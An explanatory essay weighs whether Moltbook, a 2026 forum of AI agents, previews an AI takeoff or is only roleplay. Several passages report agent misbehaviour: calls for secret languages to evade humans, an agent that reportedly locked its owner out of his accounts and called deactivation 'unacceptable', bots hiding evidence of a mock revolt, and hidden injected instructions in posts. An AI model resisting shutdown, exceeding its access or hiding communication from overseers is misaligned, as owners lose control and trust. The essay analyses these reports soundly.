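# Do societies of AI agents give early evidence of an AI takeoff, or only of roleplay?

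## Agent societies, takeoff and the argument of January 2026

An agent society is a population of AI agents that can read and respond to one another over time. The best-known example is Moltbook, an internet forum where AI agents post and humans, at least officially, only watch. The American entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January 2026. Bots had imitated Reddit users years earlier, and researchers had often left two language models to talk to each other. But Moltbook brought tens of thousands of agents together in public, and many of them had access to their owners' files and accounts.

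Within two days, people who work on AI were arguing about what it meant. Some saw early, clumsy signs of an AI takeoff, a period in which AI's capability and effect on the world grow much faster than before. Others saw language models acting out Reddit threads and science fiction. Following one agent through a single visit to the site clears up some of the mystery.

### How an agent gets onto Moltbook

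An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, with tools and memory, so that it can take actions instead of only answering and then waiting, as a chatbot does. The program sends the model a text with its instructions, a record of what has happened so far and a list of available tools. If the text the model writes back contains a command, such as one to open a file or fetch a web page, the program carries it out, adds the result to the record and calls the model again.

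Most agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, free software that the Austrian engineer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. He called it Clawdbot and Moltbot before settling on OpenClaw on 30 January, and people writing that week used all three names. Will Douglas Heaven described it as a kind of harness that connects a model such as Anthropic's Claude to email, browsers and messaging apps, in an MIT Technology Review article reposted by SoylentNews. Huamani (2026) explained in the Associated Press article *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* that OpenClaw runs on the owner's machine, so it can read and manage the files there directly.

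The owner installs OpenClaw, connects it to a model and writes a persona file, called SOUL.md, that sets the agent's character, purpose and limits. The University of Melbourne's *What the Moltbook experiment is teaching us about AI* compares this file to an ordinary prompt, a few lines about how the owner would like the agent to behave. An owner who wants the agent to found a religion as a joke can write the whole religion into the file.

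OpenClaw gains new abilities through "skills", which the British software developer Simon Willison describes as zip files of written instructions with optional scripts. The owner tells the agent to join Moltbook by pointing it to the site's skill file, and the agent follows the instructions there to install the skill and register an account. The owner then confirms that the agent is theirs by posting on X.

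The skill file also adds Moltbook to the agent's scheduled tasks, so from then on the agent visits without anyone having to ask. How often it visits is unclear, since Willison reports an interval of four hours or more and Schlicht has said about 30 minutes.

When the agent visits the site, it runs one command to fetch posts and another to post or comment. Both go through an API, an interface for programs. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, Scott Alexander's blog post touring the site, notes that humans have no visible button for posting. The model's input includes the fetched posts, the persona file and any notes the agent has saved, and the model uses all of these to write its reply.

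This exchange does not change the model itself. What one agent learns from another lasts only while it remains in the input or in a saved note. In one of the most upvoted early posts that Alexander found, an agent complained about this limit and reported that it had registered a second account because it had lost track of its first.

Owners can influence what their agents post a little or a lot. Alexander supposes that some owners tell the agent "Post about whatever you want", some suggest a topic, and some supply text for it to post word for word. A person can also send the API commands without an agent, so readers cannot be sure who wrote a post on Moltbook.

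In issue 443 of his newsletter *Import AI*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) emphasized the combination of OpenClaw and Moltbook. OpenClaw lets an agent take many actions without its owner, and Moltbook gives all such agents a shared scratchpad, meaning lasting text that many agents can read and write. Either one alone would probably have drawn much less attention.

### From the launch to Meta

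Schlicht has said he wanted his agent to do more than answer email, and he directed it to build a place where bots could spend their "SPARE TIME with their own kind". He wrote none of the code himself. Axios' *No humans needed* reported that by Friday 30 January, tens of thousands of agents were using the site, some had started a religion called Crustafarianism, and a cryptocurrency launched alongside the forum had risen more than 1,800% in a day.

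Much of the content was less exotic. The most upvoted post that Alexander found described a routine coding task done competently. The LessWrong post *Welcome to Moltbook* recorded a first look at the site a day later, on 31 January, when cryptocurrency promoters were crowding the top and the rest seemed "normal and imitative and performative". On the same day, the news site 404 Media reported that an open database let anyone take control of any agent on the forum. The site went offline for repairs and reset every agent's access key.

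In February Moltbook added a reverse CAPTCHA, a garbled arithmetic puzzle that a language model can solve within the time limit but a human generally cannot. A human can easily get past it with a script that hands the puzzle to a model. Steinberger announced on 14 February that he was joining OpenAI. On 10 March Meta bought Moltbook for an undisclosed price and said the team would join its Superintelligence Labs. The forum is still running, and on 6 June its front page showed about 2.9 million registered agents, about 207,000 of them marked as human-verified.

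### What "takeoff" means

The idea of a fast takeoff goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". A slow takeoff is usually defined, following a 2018 proposal by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output has never come close to doubling in four years. Both kinds of takeoff depend on a feedback loop, a process whose output speeds it up, as when AI systems help build better AI systems.

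In January 2026, people used "takeoff" to refer to the number of AI actors as well as to speed. Older stories about AI catastrophe mostly feature one system that outgrows everything else, but the columnist Ross Douthat, quoted in *Welcome to Moltbook*, thought the forum pointed to a group of AIs "with moderate capacities" that might radicalise one another. The LessWrong post accepts that this could happen but says it doesn't make a single powerful AI any less worrying. It also notes that most of the agents were instances of one model, Claude Opus 4.5. A hundred thousand agents with separate owners, files and instructions are many actors in one sense, but if they share a model, they may also share its habits and blind spots, and could then all fail in the same way at once.

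People also used "takeoff" to mean disorder. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argued in remarks reported by Dataconomy that a swarm of agents could cause coordinated havoc without consciousness, malice or a unified plan, as long as the agents had tools that reach real systems. On this view, a takeoff might look more like a wave of serious computer security incidents than a coup.

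Rapid AI improvement, large numbers of agents and disorder can occur separately. One company could improve a single system very quickly and keep it under control throughout, while a million agents could spam and swindle one another for years without any AI system getting better. Moltbook had many actors and much disorder from its first weekend, but it offered almost no evidence about the speed of AI improvement. The number of accounts and the price of the coin both rose sharply, but neither measures what AI systems can do. On that Friday the entrepreneur Bill Lee posted "We're in the singularity", meaning the moment when technology overtakes human intelligence, and Elon Musk replied "Yeah". They were making a claim about capability, but they were looking at a large group of agents.

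### Mollick and Karpathy

Two people framed the dispute in the terms still used. One was Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School who writes widely on the use of AI. He posted on 30 January that Moltbook gave a vivid sense of how weird a takeoff might be, but that the site itself was an artefact of roleplaying. In another post, which Dataconomy quoted, he wrote that the site was "creating a shared fictional context for a bunch of AIs". He expected "coordinated storylines" to produce some very weird outcomes.

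The site's design makes his point easy to see, because one agent's post becomes part of the next agent's input. If the post opens a story about machines that wake up, a system that continues text will tend to continue the story, and its continuation becomes input for later agents. A roleplay artefact, in this sense, is behaviour that a model produces by continuing a familiar script or playing an assigned character. Such behaviour is weak evidence of what the model would do outside that script or role.

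On the same day, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later worked at Tesla, called the events on Moltbook "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing I have seen recently". He wrote that people's agents were "self-organizing on a Reddit-like site for AIs" and discussing various topics, "even how to speak privately". His post spread widely, but Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reports that the screenshots he was quoting "turned out to be fake". Heaven's article adds that the Moltbook post they showed had reportedly been placed by a human to advertise an app.

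Karpathy answered the charge of hype in a second, longer post. He granted that the site was a "dumpster fire" of spam, scams and prompted or fake content, and he advised people not to run the software on their computers. He then moved his claim to different ground. Nobody had seen so many agents, 150,000 by his count, "wired up via a global, persistent, agent-first scratchpad". Each was fairly capable and had its own context, data, knowledge and tools, and "the network of all that at this scale is simply unprecedented". He might be overhyping what people saw that day, he wrote, but "I am not overhyping large networks of autonomous LLM agents in principle". (An LLM is a large language model.)

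Press coverage exaggerated the disagreement between Mollick and Karpathy. Mollick allowed that a real takeoff might look something like Moltbook, and Karpathy allowed that most of the content was rubbish. They differ in that Mollick judged Moltbook by what the agents wrote, while Karpathy, in his second post, judged it by how many agents there were and what connected them. The fake screenshots therefore seriously weaken Karpathy's first post but hardly affect his second, which would stand even if every famous post on the site were a hoax. An error in the count of 150,000 agents would weaken the second post more, and there are reasons to doubt that count. The size of the network also does not show that any agent on it meant what it posted.

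### Why the most alarming posts prove little

The posts that frightened people most were calls for private communication, in which several agents proposed encrypted channels or an "agent-only language". Fortune (2026) collected some of the headlines that followed, including one about bots inventing a secret language to avoid humans. The fact that a takeoff story would contain such posts does not by itself make them evidence for the takeoff view.

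Diagnostic evidence is an observation that is more probable under one hypothesis than under its rival. Take two hypotheses about Moltbook. On the "preview" hypothesis, the agents show early signs of the coordination that would mark a real takeoff. On the "roleplay" hypothesis, they are continuing scripts. The rule for changing one's mind between the two is short:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the observation if preview ÷ probability of the observation if roleplay)

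Suppose a reader gives the preview hypothesis a one in five chance, or odds of 1 to 4, and then sees a post calling for a private agent language. Suppose also that such a post was 90% likely to appear if the agents were really starting to coordinate, and just as likely if they were only playing. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.9, or 1, so the post leaves the odds at 1 to 4, however unsettling it is to read.

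The figure of 90% is invented, but a high number on the roleplay side is easy to defend. Fortune points out that the training data contain many messages from sites such as Reddit, where people constantly ask to continue a conversation in private. A forum with hundreds of thousands of posts will also probably contain nearly any kind of post at least once. People share screenshots of the strangest ones, so a reader who sees only those screenshots learns very little about the rest of the forum.

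The result is different when an observation is more likely under one hypothesis than the other. Suppose agents moved to a private channel and kept using it for their ordinary work, away from the forum and its audience, and that this was 30% likely under the preview hypothesis and 5% likely under the roleplay hypothesis. The ratio is 6, so odds of 1 to 4 become 6 to 4, and a reader who began at 20% should now be at 60%. These figures are also invented, but they show that an observation can be fairly improbable under both hypotheses and still change a reader's estimate a lot, while one that is almost certain under both changes it little or not at all.

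In this case, human marketing was a third explanation, alongside coordination and roleplay. Fortune reports that a researcher traced the three most viral screenshots about private communication and found that two were linked to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps, while the third showed a post that did not exist. Asking the agents does not settle the matter either. *Welcome to Moltbook* reproduces a reply in which the agent behind one of the encryption posts said that its owner could read everything and that the encryption only kept third parties out. That may be true, but one would expect a similar reply from a coordinating agent, an agent playing a part, or an owner promoting a product.

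### Four questions that could separate the views

The text of a post rarely shows which hypothesis is right, so the argument has to rely on evidence beyond the text. Alexander took this approach in a follow-up, Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, where he asked how "real" differs from "roleplaying" and looked for the difference in causes and effects outside the site. Four questions matter most.

How to interpret the posts depends on who wrote them. If a person dictated a manifesto, it is evidence about that person, and neither Mollick's account nor Karpathy's is needed to explain it.

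Karpathy's and Mollick's accounts both depend on agents influencing one another. Karpathy's worry about a shared scratchpad requires that agents pick something up from it, whether a useful trick, a malicious instruction or a delusion. If agents ignore each other's posts and leave unchanged, then 150,000 of them amount to 150,000 separate performances. Mollick's account also requires some influence, since agents must take up each other's ideas to share a fiction, but that influence could end when the agents leave.

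The view that agent societies preview a takeoff gains real support only if a group finds or does something that one of its agents would not have found or done alone with the same time and tools. More agents will produce more text and spam even if the group can do nothing that its members can't.

A takeoff in the sense of Good or Christiano also needs the feedback loop, in which the agents' work makes the next AI systems arrive sooner or turn out more capable. Without that loop, agents could write their own posts, change one another's behaviour and achieve things together that none could achieve alone, and the result might still be only a new kind of disorder on the internet.

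## The case that agent societies only show roleplay

People who see only roleplay on Moltbook mostly accept that language models wrote a large share of the posts. They argue that the models wrote what their training and the setting made likely, so the posts aren't evidence of plans or coordination. Willison told the New York Times that one bot wonders whether it is conscious, others reply, and "they just play out science fiction scenarios". He called most of the content "complete slop", though he also took the site as evidence that agents had become much more powerful over the preceding months. The Economist similarly explained the agents' introspective posts by saying that training data contain a lot of social media, which agents on a social network will probably reproduce.

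The best-known name for this view is "AI theater", Will Douglas Heaven's description of Moltbook in MIT Technology Review. Heaven describes even the bot-written posts as "more puppetry than autonomy" in the article's central passage, which the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) reproduced in *On Moltbook*. Heaven also quotes Cobus Greyling of Kore.ai, which builds agents for businesses, as saying that "nothing happens without explicit human direction".

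The roleplay argument makes two claims, that people control what the agents post and that the agents are only imitating, and the second is much easier to defend. As Greyling says, an owner has to set up the agent and describe how it should behave, but the agent then returns to the site on a schedule and can post without anyone choosing what it says. The imitation claim would hold even if nobody had dictated posts or posed as an agent, though some people did. Platformer noted that when Alexander connected his own agent to the site, its posts read much like the others.

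### From training data to manifesto

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text, and its output is a draw from them. For a post on Moltbook, the relevant probability is

P(post | forum format and recent posts, persona file, owner's instructions)

where the bar means "given". Training fixed these probabilities before the agent ever visited Moltbook. The items after the bar then decide which of the many things the model could write becomes likely on a particular visit.

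Mollick told Huamani that because models have been trained on Reddit and science fiction about AI, an agent sent to Moltbook will write "something that looks very much like a Reddit comment with AI tropes". People have written about thinking machines for a century, and in many of the best-known stories the machine becomes conscious, resents its makers or hides something from them. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026), an analysis of how agents talk on Moltbook, adopts Murray Shanahan and colleagues' earlier description of language models as "chameleons". On this view, a model takes on whatever character suits the context, so its posts don't express a single underlying character.

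The forum's layout supplies much of that context. Moltbook has threads, upvotes and topic forums modelled on Reddit's, so an agent needs no instruction to write like a Reddit user. Leif Weatherby, director of the Digital Theory Lab at New York University, argues in CNA's *Are AI bots on Moltbook plotting a Marxist revolution* that every post represents a genre, such as the manifesto or the do-it-yourself discussion.

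Agents and their owners soon built imitations of other websites. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander looked at AgentChan, modelled on 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, and MoltHub, modelled on a pornography site. The agents on AgentChan correctly used greentext, 4chan's format for telling a story in short green lines, but their posts weren't especially offensive, and the posts on MoltHub weren't especially pornographic. This is one reader's impression, but it is evidence against the simplest version of the imitation argument, that an agent copies whatever site it is on. The layout seems to have changed the form of the posts more than it changed the behaviour the models had learned in training.

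The persona file assigns a character more directly. Alexander found Captain Clawd, an agent that talks like a pirate, and OpenRabbi, one that talks like a rabbi. He thought them "maximally boring" and assumed their owners had given them a silly prompt. An agent's job can also suggest a character. One owner used an agent for reminders of Islamic prayer times, and on Moltbook it took on the personality of a Muslim jurist and commented on the issues of the day from the perspective of Islamic philosophy.

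Owners also give their agents goals. One owner reportedly told an agent called sam_altman to "save the environment", and it posted long-winded comments across the forum urging other agents to conserve water by writing less. An agent told to go viral could draw on the many viral posts in its training data. On a forum for AIs whose human visitors share screenshots, a call for a robot uprising is an obvious candidate.

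These conditions alone can produce the famous kinds of post. An agent with a Marxist persona on a political thread writes a manifesto about the exploitation of bots. An agent's complaint about its owner is a Reddit complaint about a boss, with "my boss" changed to "my human".

The talk of secret languages has a more specific source, a 2017 panic over Facebook chatbots. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at Facebook and Georgia Tech trained chatbots to bargain over books, hats and balls. The bots had no incentive to keep to English and drifted into a shorthand, in which "i i can i i i everything else" meant that the speaker would take three items and leave the rest. The researchers only adjusted the set-up, because they wanted bots that could bargain with people, but newspapers reported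 that Facebook had shut the bots down after they invented their own language. Dhruv Batra, who worked on the experiment, calls the Moltbook posts "an echo of an echo of an echo", noting that models have since trained on that coverage as well.

The comparison with Facebook's 2017 bots is one of the better arguments for the roleplay view. Those bots used a shorthand, without announcing it, because it helped them reach deals, which their training rewarded. The Moltbook agents instead posted publicly, in plain English, that agents ought to have a private language. Kahn adds that their models were no longer in training, so nothing they did on the site could reinforce a new code. Agents could still agree on a code and save it in their notes, but Kahn also thinks that a bot asking for an encrypted channel probably has no objective that the channel would serve.

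Because each agent's input includes the others' posts, a hundred agents can also seem to converge on a shared goal while each is only responding to its input. Sharma's *Moltbook hype fades as bot-only social network turns out be 'AI theatre'*, citing Heaven's article, reports that Vijoy Pandey of Outshift, part of Cisco, said the activity looked like large-scale coordination at first glance, but the conversations were mostly meaningless and the agents had no shared goals.

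### Stories that never happened

Readers can occasionally check a post against the facts, and some of these checks support the roleplay view. N8 Programs, an X user, reported that their agent, running on GLM-4.7-Flash, had posted about a conversation with "its human" even though the two had never interacted. The owner guessed that 90% of the anecdotes on Moltbook weren't real.

Alexander admits in Astral Codex Ten that another invented story almost fooled him. An agent thanked another agent for a new workflow and recalled that it "used to spend weeks debating" software architecture. Alexander objects that no AI could think about architecture for weeks, and that agents of this kind had only existed for a few weeks. A different agent remarked that rereading *Accelerando*, Charles Stross's novel about AI, "as an AI is different". Alexander asked what it had been the last time it read the book,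 since the remark implies that it was not an AI then.

Weatherby cites a since-deleted post in which an agent claimed it had spent $1,100 of its owner's money in a day and couldn't remember why. He doubts that this happened. In CNA he compares the post to the "I screwed up" confessions common on Reddit, and notes that Moltbook tells agents to post and engage but doesn't tell them to be truthful. The Argument likewise called the agents' stories about their owners "probably invented", while conceding that most posts on Reddit probably aren't true either.

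Unlike the calls for secret languages, these inventions help distinguish roleplay from reports of what agents had been doing. An agent with little in its notes still has to post something, and the genre calls for a personal story, so roleplay makes an invented anecdote likely. If the posts were such reports, accounts of conversations that never took place should be rare. An agent's complaint on Moltbook that its owner mistreats it is therefore poor evidence of mistreatment or resentment.

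Some anecdotes have been corroborated, however. In his first tour of the site for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander suspected that one story about an owner was a hallucination, because the agent dated it to the previous year, when OpenClaw barely existed. Other agents were also sceptical, but one called Emma said that the owner had confirmed the story on Reddit, and Alexander found the post, which was about eight months old. Nobody has checked a random sample of anecdotes against the owners' memories, so the share that agents invent is unknown.

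### Conversations that turn strange without a forum

Some of Moltbook's oddest content resembles what language models produce without a forum. Anthropic's May 2025 system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 described an attractor for conversations, which is a state they tend to reach from many different starting points. Anthropic's researchers connected two instances of a model, told them briefly that they were free to do as they liked, and let them talk.

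In 90 to 100% of these conversations, the two instances soon turned to consciousness and their own existence. In 200 conversations of 30 turns each between copies of Claude Opus 4, the word "consciousness" appeared in every one, about 96 times on average. Most of the conversations moved on to gratitude and then to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, strings of emoji and finally something close to silence. One transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it hadn't trained the models to behave this way. In tests where the model had a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one, about 13% of conversations also reached this state within 50 turns.

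A small bias could cause this when each reply becomes the input for the next. Suppose every message is 10% more effusive than the one it answers. After 30 messages, the effusiveness has grown by a factor of 1.1³⁰, or about 17. The 10% is invented, but the example shows how two copies of a model can become far more effusive together than either would be in a single reply. Such a spiral has less chance to develop on Moltbook, where more than 90% of posts never get a response, according to a count that Weatherby cites.

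Adele Lopez described a related pattern in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a LessWrong post from September 2025, though her cases came from conversations between chatbots and people. Most involved OpenAI's GPT-4o. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander calls the quasi-religious texts from these conversations Spiralism. They usually describe in flowery language how the light of consciousness has come out of the void to awaken the AI, and they often use the spiral as a symbol. The human partner is the "Flamebearer", who has to complete an endless initiation with the AI and then help it awaken others.

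Moltbook had a faith called Emergence that kept most of this but dropped the Flamebearer, the human partner. One agent promoted it in comments on hundreds of posts. Alexander concluded that the human partner had always been optional. Crustafarianism, the lobster religion, uses similar imagery but struck him as more playful and more fake than Emergence.

Both patterns are older than Moltbook and need only two participants, which supports the roleplay view. According to Platformer, Claude's known tendency to discuss consciousness probably explains why the subject was so popular on the site. Platformer also describes Act I, a 2024 project by a pseudonymous researcher called janus, in which bots in a shared chat tried to stage a revolution, backed out and then tried to hide the evidence. If small groups of models already produced scripture and failed uprisings, we learn very little about the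 effect of a larger group from finding both on Moltbook.

But the attractors don't fit the puppetry explanation. Anthropic's open-ended conversations had no Reddit layout, persona file or owner hoping to go viral, and they still turned strange. It isn't obvious which script the models were continuing. Two speakers lapsing into Sanskrit and then silence is not a familiar scene on Reddit or in science fiction, though the training data surely include plenty of religious and New Age writing.

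Roleplay is supposed to be poor evidence of what a model would do outside the script. But spiritual bliss appeared both in conversations with no script and in conversations whose script called for something quite different, so it looks more like a stable disposition of the trained model. This matters to anyone planning to run many copies of that model, because they will all share the disposition. The attractors therefore strengthen the case that the society itself added little, but they also make its strange behaviour harder to dismiss.

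### What a performance can still teach

Roleplay can still be worth watching, and Mollick never claimed otherwise. It can convey how weird a takeoff might be even if the agents mean nothing they say. Casey Newton makes a similar point in Platformer. He writes that people can't easily predict how they would feel watching agents discuss humans and what to do about them, and that Moltbook lets them find out "if you're willing to suspend your disbelief". It also let them see how fast agents work, since all of this took five days.

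The performance alarmed some readers. One commenter on Alexander's first post wrote that it had moved them from seeing AI as a threat worth monitoring to "dear God, what have we done?" Another, who had generally been sceptical of AI safety, wanted the agents killed immediately. Alexander replied that he was surprised that someone had started fearing AIs because they were behaving in a cute and relatable way.

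His surprise suggests that people who learn from a performance learn whatever the script makes vivid. An agent that mourns its lost memories is touching or creepy, while one that holds its owner's passwords and obeys a stranger's hidden instruction is just a security flaw. Yet Kahn cites an analysis that found such instructions in 2.6% of posts. A real takeoff might consist mostly of agents finishing engineering work, without manifestos, and people who had learned from Moltbook what to look for could miss it.

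Schneier endorses another lesson, from the researcher Juergen Nittner II. Nittner expects AI content to become so cheap to make and so hard to detect that ordinary people can only respond to anything online with "bewildered disbelief". On that reading, Moltbook previewed confusion among humans rather than an AI takeoff.

### When the script includes commands

Even if imitation explains everything the agents wrote, they could still do more than write. An agent that continues a story about a machine locking out its owner could write the next step as a command, and the program would carry it out. Kahn attributes the posts to imitation, but he writes that because the bots have tools, the difference between mimicking a plot and plotting "may become somewhat moot", and that they could do real damage "even if they know not what they do".

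The agent with orders to save the environment may be an example. Its owner wrote on X that it had locked him out of his accounts, and the agent posted that the risk of deactivation was "unacceptable". He said that after about four hours, a friend unplugged the small computer it was running on. The owner may have staged some or all of this. If his account is accurate, the agent really did lock him out, even though its post was a science fiction cliché.

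Weatherby argues in CNA that everything on Moltbook is "just words, at least so far", and that language models are storytellers and only metaphorically agents. But in the same essay he writes that AI agents "make language into a joystick for the world". If that is right, agents can affect the world through words, so it isn't very reassuring that words are all they produce.

A better defence of the roleplay view is that the script an agent follows depends on its context. When the agent's input contains a spreadsheet instead of the forum, it will probably work on the spreadsheet. The roleplay view can therefore predict that alarming behaviour will mostly stay on the forum. It needs a testable prediction because imitation alone can explain almost any post, including the plain coding stories that the agents upvoted most. Alexander's test of causes and effects outside the site is one way to check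 this prediction. However, 13% of task conversations drifted into spiritual bliss, which is a reason not to be too sure that the prediction holds.

The defence also depends on how developers train the models. Kahn says they learn mostly from human text and only "a tiny bit" from reinforcement learning, in which training rewards behaviour that achieves a goal. That probably understates the role of reinforcement learning even in early 2026, when developers were using it heavily to teach models to write code and operate computers. An agent could have picked up its style of posting from Reddit and its persistence with tools from training that rewarded finished tasks. In that case its posts, whether lurid or dull, would be a poor guide to whether its actions were harmful.

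Batra expects the picture to change further if developers build agents that keep learning as they act. Such agents might well invent private codes when they have to cooperate, as agents did in 2017 OpenAI research by Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel, where training rewarded them for coordinating on tasks. The roleplay argument is most convincing for agents with nothing to accomplish together, like those on Moltbook in its first week, and applies much less to agents trained with rewards for finishing a shared task.

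## The case that their scale makes them a preview of takeoff

The roleplay argument explains individual posts, and Andrej Karpathy accepted much of it on the same day that he called Moltbook "takeoff-adjacent". In his second post, late on Friday 30 January (Ma, 2026, *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk*), he based his case on the network rather than on individual posts.

### Karpathy's argument

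Karpathy called the site a "dumpster fire" but kept his main claim and gave an argument for it. Fortune reported that he "backtracked" with that remark, which is half right, because he did concede a lot. He acknowledged that this was clearly not the first time anyone had put language models in a loop to talk to each other. He had also run his own agent on an isolated computer and was scared even then.

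He began with the 150,000 or so agents, each with its own data, tools and instructions, and the scratchpad they shared. He then argued that it is very difficult to anticipate the "second order effects" of such networks, meaning the effects of agents responding to what other agents have done. Presumably this is because an owner can only test how one agent responds to one input. On a shared scratchpad, agents respond to what other agents wrote in response to inputs of their own, and nobody can test all the combinations in advance.

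Finally, he wrote that most of the disagreement was between people who look at "the current point" and people who look at "the current slope". He thought the current point was a mess, but that agents were becoming more capable and more numerous, and that their networks would grow, "possibly into ~millions".

Karpathy also thought that texts might spread from agent to agent like viruses, and that jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, might keep improving. Other possibilities he listed were "weird attractor states", delusions in both agents and humans, and correlated activity like that of a botnet, a network of hijacked computers controlled together. He doubted that a coordinated "skynet", the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films, was on its way, though he thought the site resembled "the toddler version" of many takeoff stories. But he was sure, in the passage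 Ma quotes, of "a complete mess of a computer security nightmare at scale".

Almost everything on this list is a kind of disorder, and none of it requires AI systems to improve faster. Even if every item came true, this would be a takeoff only in the loosest sense people were using that week. The list is also hard to prove wrong, because Karpathy wrote that these things "may" happen and gave no dates or amounts. A single text virus would count in his favour, but a year without any of these events would hardly count against him. The list is more useful as a guide to what researchers should look for than as a forecast.

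### How new was it?

Karpathy called the network "simply unprecedented". If he meant the number of agents, he was wrong.

Comparisons usually start with Generative Agents, a 2023 experiment with 25 agents in a simulated town. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) compares Moltbook with that experiment and with Project Sid, which put about 1,000 agents into the game Minecraft in 2024. It calls Moltbook the largest public, lasting, agent-only platform to date. With those qualifications the description is probably right, but some earlier simulations had more agents. *OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulated a social network with a million ordinary users and 196 well-followed ones. It also lists two other 2024 systems of similar or greater size, one of which reached 8.4 million by using the model to represent whole types of people, such as an age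 group, instead of individuals.

The million-user run in OASIS also involved less activity than its size suggests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes large simulations as a trade-off between computing power, running time, the number of agents and how accurately each one behaves, and notes that many agents in OASIS are inactive at any moment. In the million-user run, each ordinary user had a 1% chance of being active at each of 60 steps. That averages 0.6 activations per user, and if the draws were independent, about 55% of these users never did anything (0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55). Each step represented three minutes, so the run simulated only three hours. It used Llama 3 8B, which was a small model even in 2024.

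Chirper, which opened in April 2023, is a better comparison. It is a social network much like X, but every account is a language model. *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023) reported over 45,000 accounts that year, most of them active. *Characterizing LLM-driven Social Network* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2025) later counted over 65,000 agents and 7.7 million posts. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri, 2026) used a full year of data, with about 70,000 agents and more than 140 million posts. The last two papers report roughly the same number of agents but very different numbers of posts, so the researchers evidently collected different data.

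| Population | Year | Agents | How long it ran | Where the agents could act | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative Agents | 2023 | 25 | Days | A simulated town | Li and colleagues |
| Chirper | From 2023 | Over 65,000 | At least a year | The site, plus web search | Zhu and colleagues |
| Project Sid | 2024 | About 1,000 | Not given | Minecraft | Li and colleagues |
| OASIS | 2024 | 1,000,196 | Three simulated hours | A simulated copy of X | Yang and colleagues |
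| Moltbook | From 2026 | About 150,000 by Karpathy's count, 2.6 million by mid-February | Still running | The forum, plus the owner's computer and accounts | Li and colleagues for the later count |

Moltbook's figures are for registered accounts, many of which never posted. In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) collected nearly everything public from the site's first 12 days and found that 34,905 agents had posted and 16,419 had commented. Even if no agent did both, that makes 51,324 active agents, fewer than Chirper had. The comparison is rough, since some of Chirper's agents were surely idle too, but it makes it very doubtful that Moltbook's first fortnight broke a record for the size of a conversation.

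Persistence was not new either, since Chirper had already run for years. Its agents had many human creators, who each wrote a short character description and then watched. Li and colleagues mark Chirper's agents as having no memory of their own, but *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) describes agents that each drew on a memory of past posts and actions and could search the web.

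Moltbook was new mainly because its agents could act outside the forum. Chirper's agents ran on its own software and could do nothing outside the site, while Moltbook's also worked with their owners' files and email. Kantrowitz (2026), in *MoltBook Is A Warning*, bases his case mainly on this difference. He accepts that the agents were mostly roleplaying, but they also "build, shop, and email", and he thinks this separates Moltbook from a lot of AIs shouting at one another. Moltbook's agents were also far more capable than Chirper's in 2023, which ran on the ChatGPT of that time.

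Karpathy's sentence can be read this way. He wrote that "the network of all that" was unprecedented, where "all that" referred to his list of capabilities, private data and tools. His claim holds up if it is about the combination, but then the 150,000 figure people repeated was the least original thing about the site.

### Which slope?

Karpathy's appeal to the slope is harder to assess because at least two things were rising, one of which was the number of agents. According to *36,000 AI Agents Are Now Speedrunning Civilization*, Moltbook went from one agent to more than 36,000 in 72 hours, doubling about every five hours. Another three days at the same rate would have produced 1.3 billion agents.

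The early growth rate did not last. Registrations did reach the millions, as Karpathy had said they might, but they rose only from about 2.6 million in mid-February to about 2.9 million in early June, or roughly 12% in nearly four months. Li and colleagues found that the number of agents posting each day peaked during the initial rush and then declined to a steady level. Fashionable websites usually grow this way. A forecast that extrapolated the first weekend's growth would have been wrong by a factor of hundreds within a week.

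The other slope is the growth in each agent's capability, and Karpathy's argument is much stronger there. But this slope did not depend on Moltbook, and nobody could measure it from the site. People who already believed that agents were improving quickly had good reason to see a clumsy network as the first of many, but the network gave doubters little reason to change their minds.

Clark extends the argument from better agents to better-equipped networks. He asks what happens when agents get a currency to trade with, when humans can post paid tasks for agents, and when agents start posting paid tasks for humans. He also asks how agents might use the scratchpad to influence "blank slate" newcomers. These changes are technically modest, and each would give agents on a forum a reason to do something together, which those on Moltbook mostly lacked. These remain open questions, because nothing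 in the first week's traffic shows how agents would respond.

### Tabarrok and Douthat

The economist Alex Tabarrok went further than Karpathy. In Marginal Revolution's *The Bots are Awakening* (2026), he wrote that the emerging superintelligence "isn't a machine, as widely predicted, but a network". He compares it to human intelligence, which he says exploded over the last few centuries "because we got smarter as a network", although individuals did not become much cleverer. He argues that machines are now doing the same thing much faster. He adds that for many questions it doesn't matter whether the agents really have wants and goals, as long as they act as if they did.

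The historical half of the analogy is sound. No living person could make a modern computer alone, yet a society of people no brighter than their ancestors makes hundreds of millions of them. But for a network of people to get smarter, its members have to know different things, some record has to keep what they learn, and something has to weed out what is false or useless, as experiments do in science and bankruptcy does among firms.

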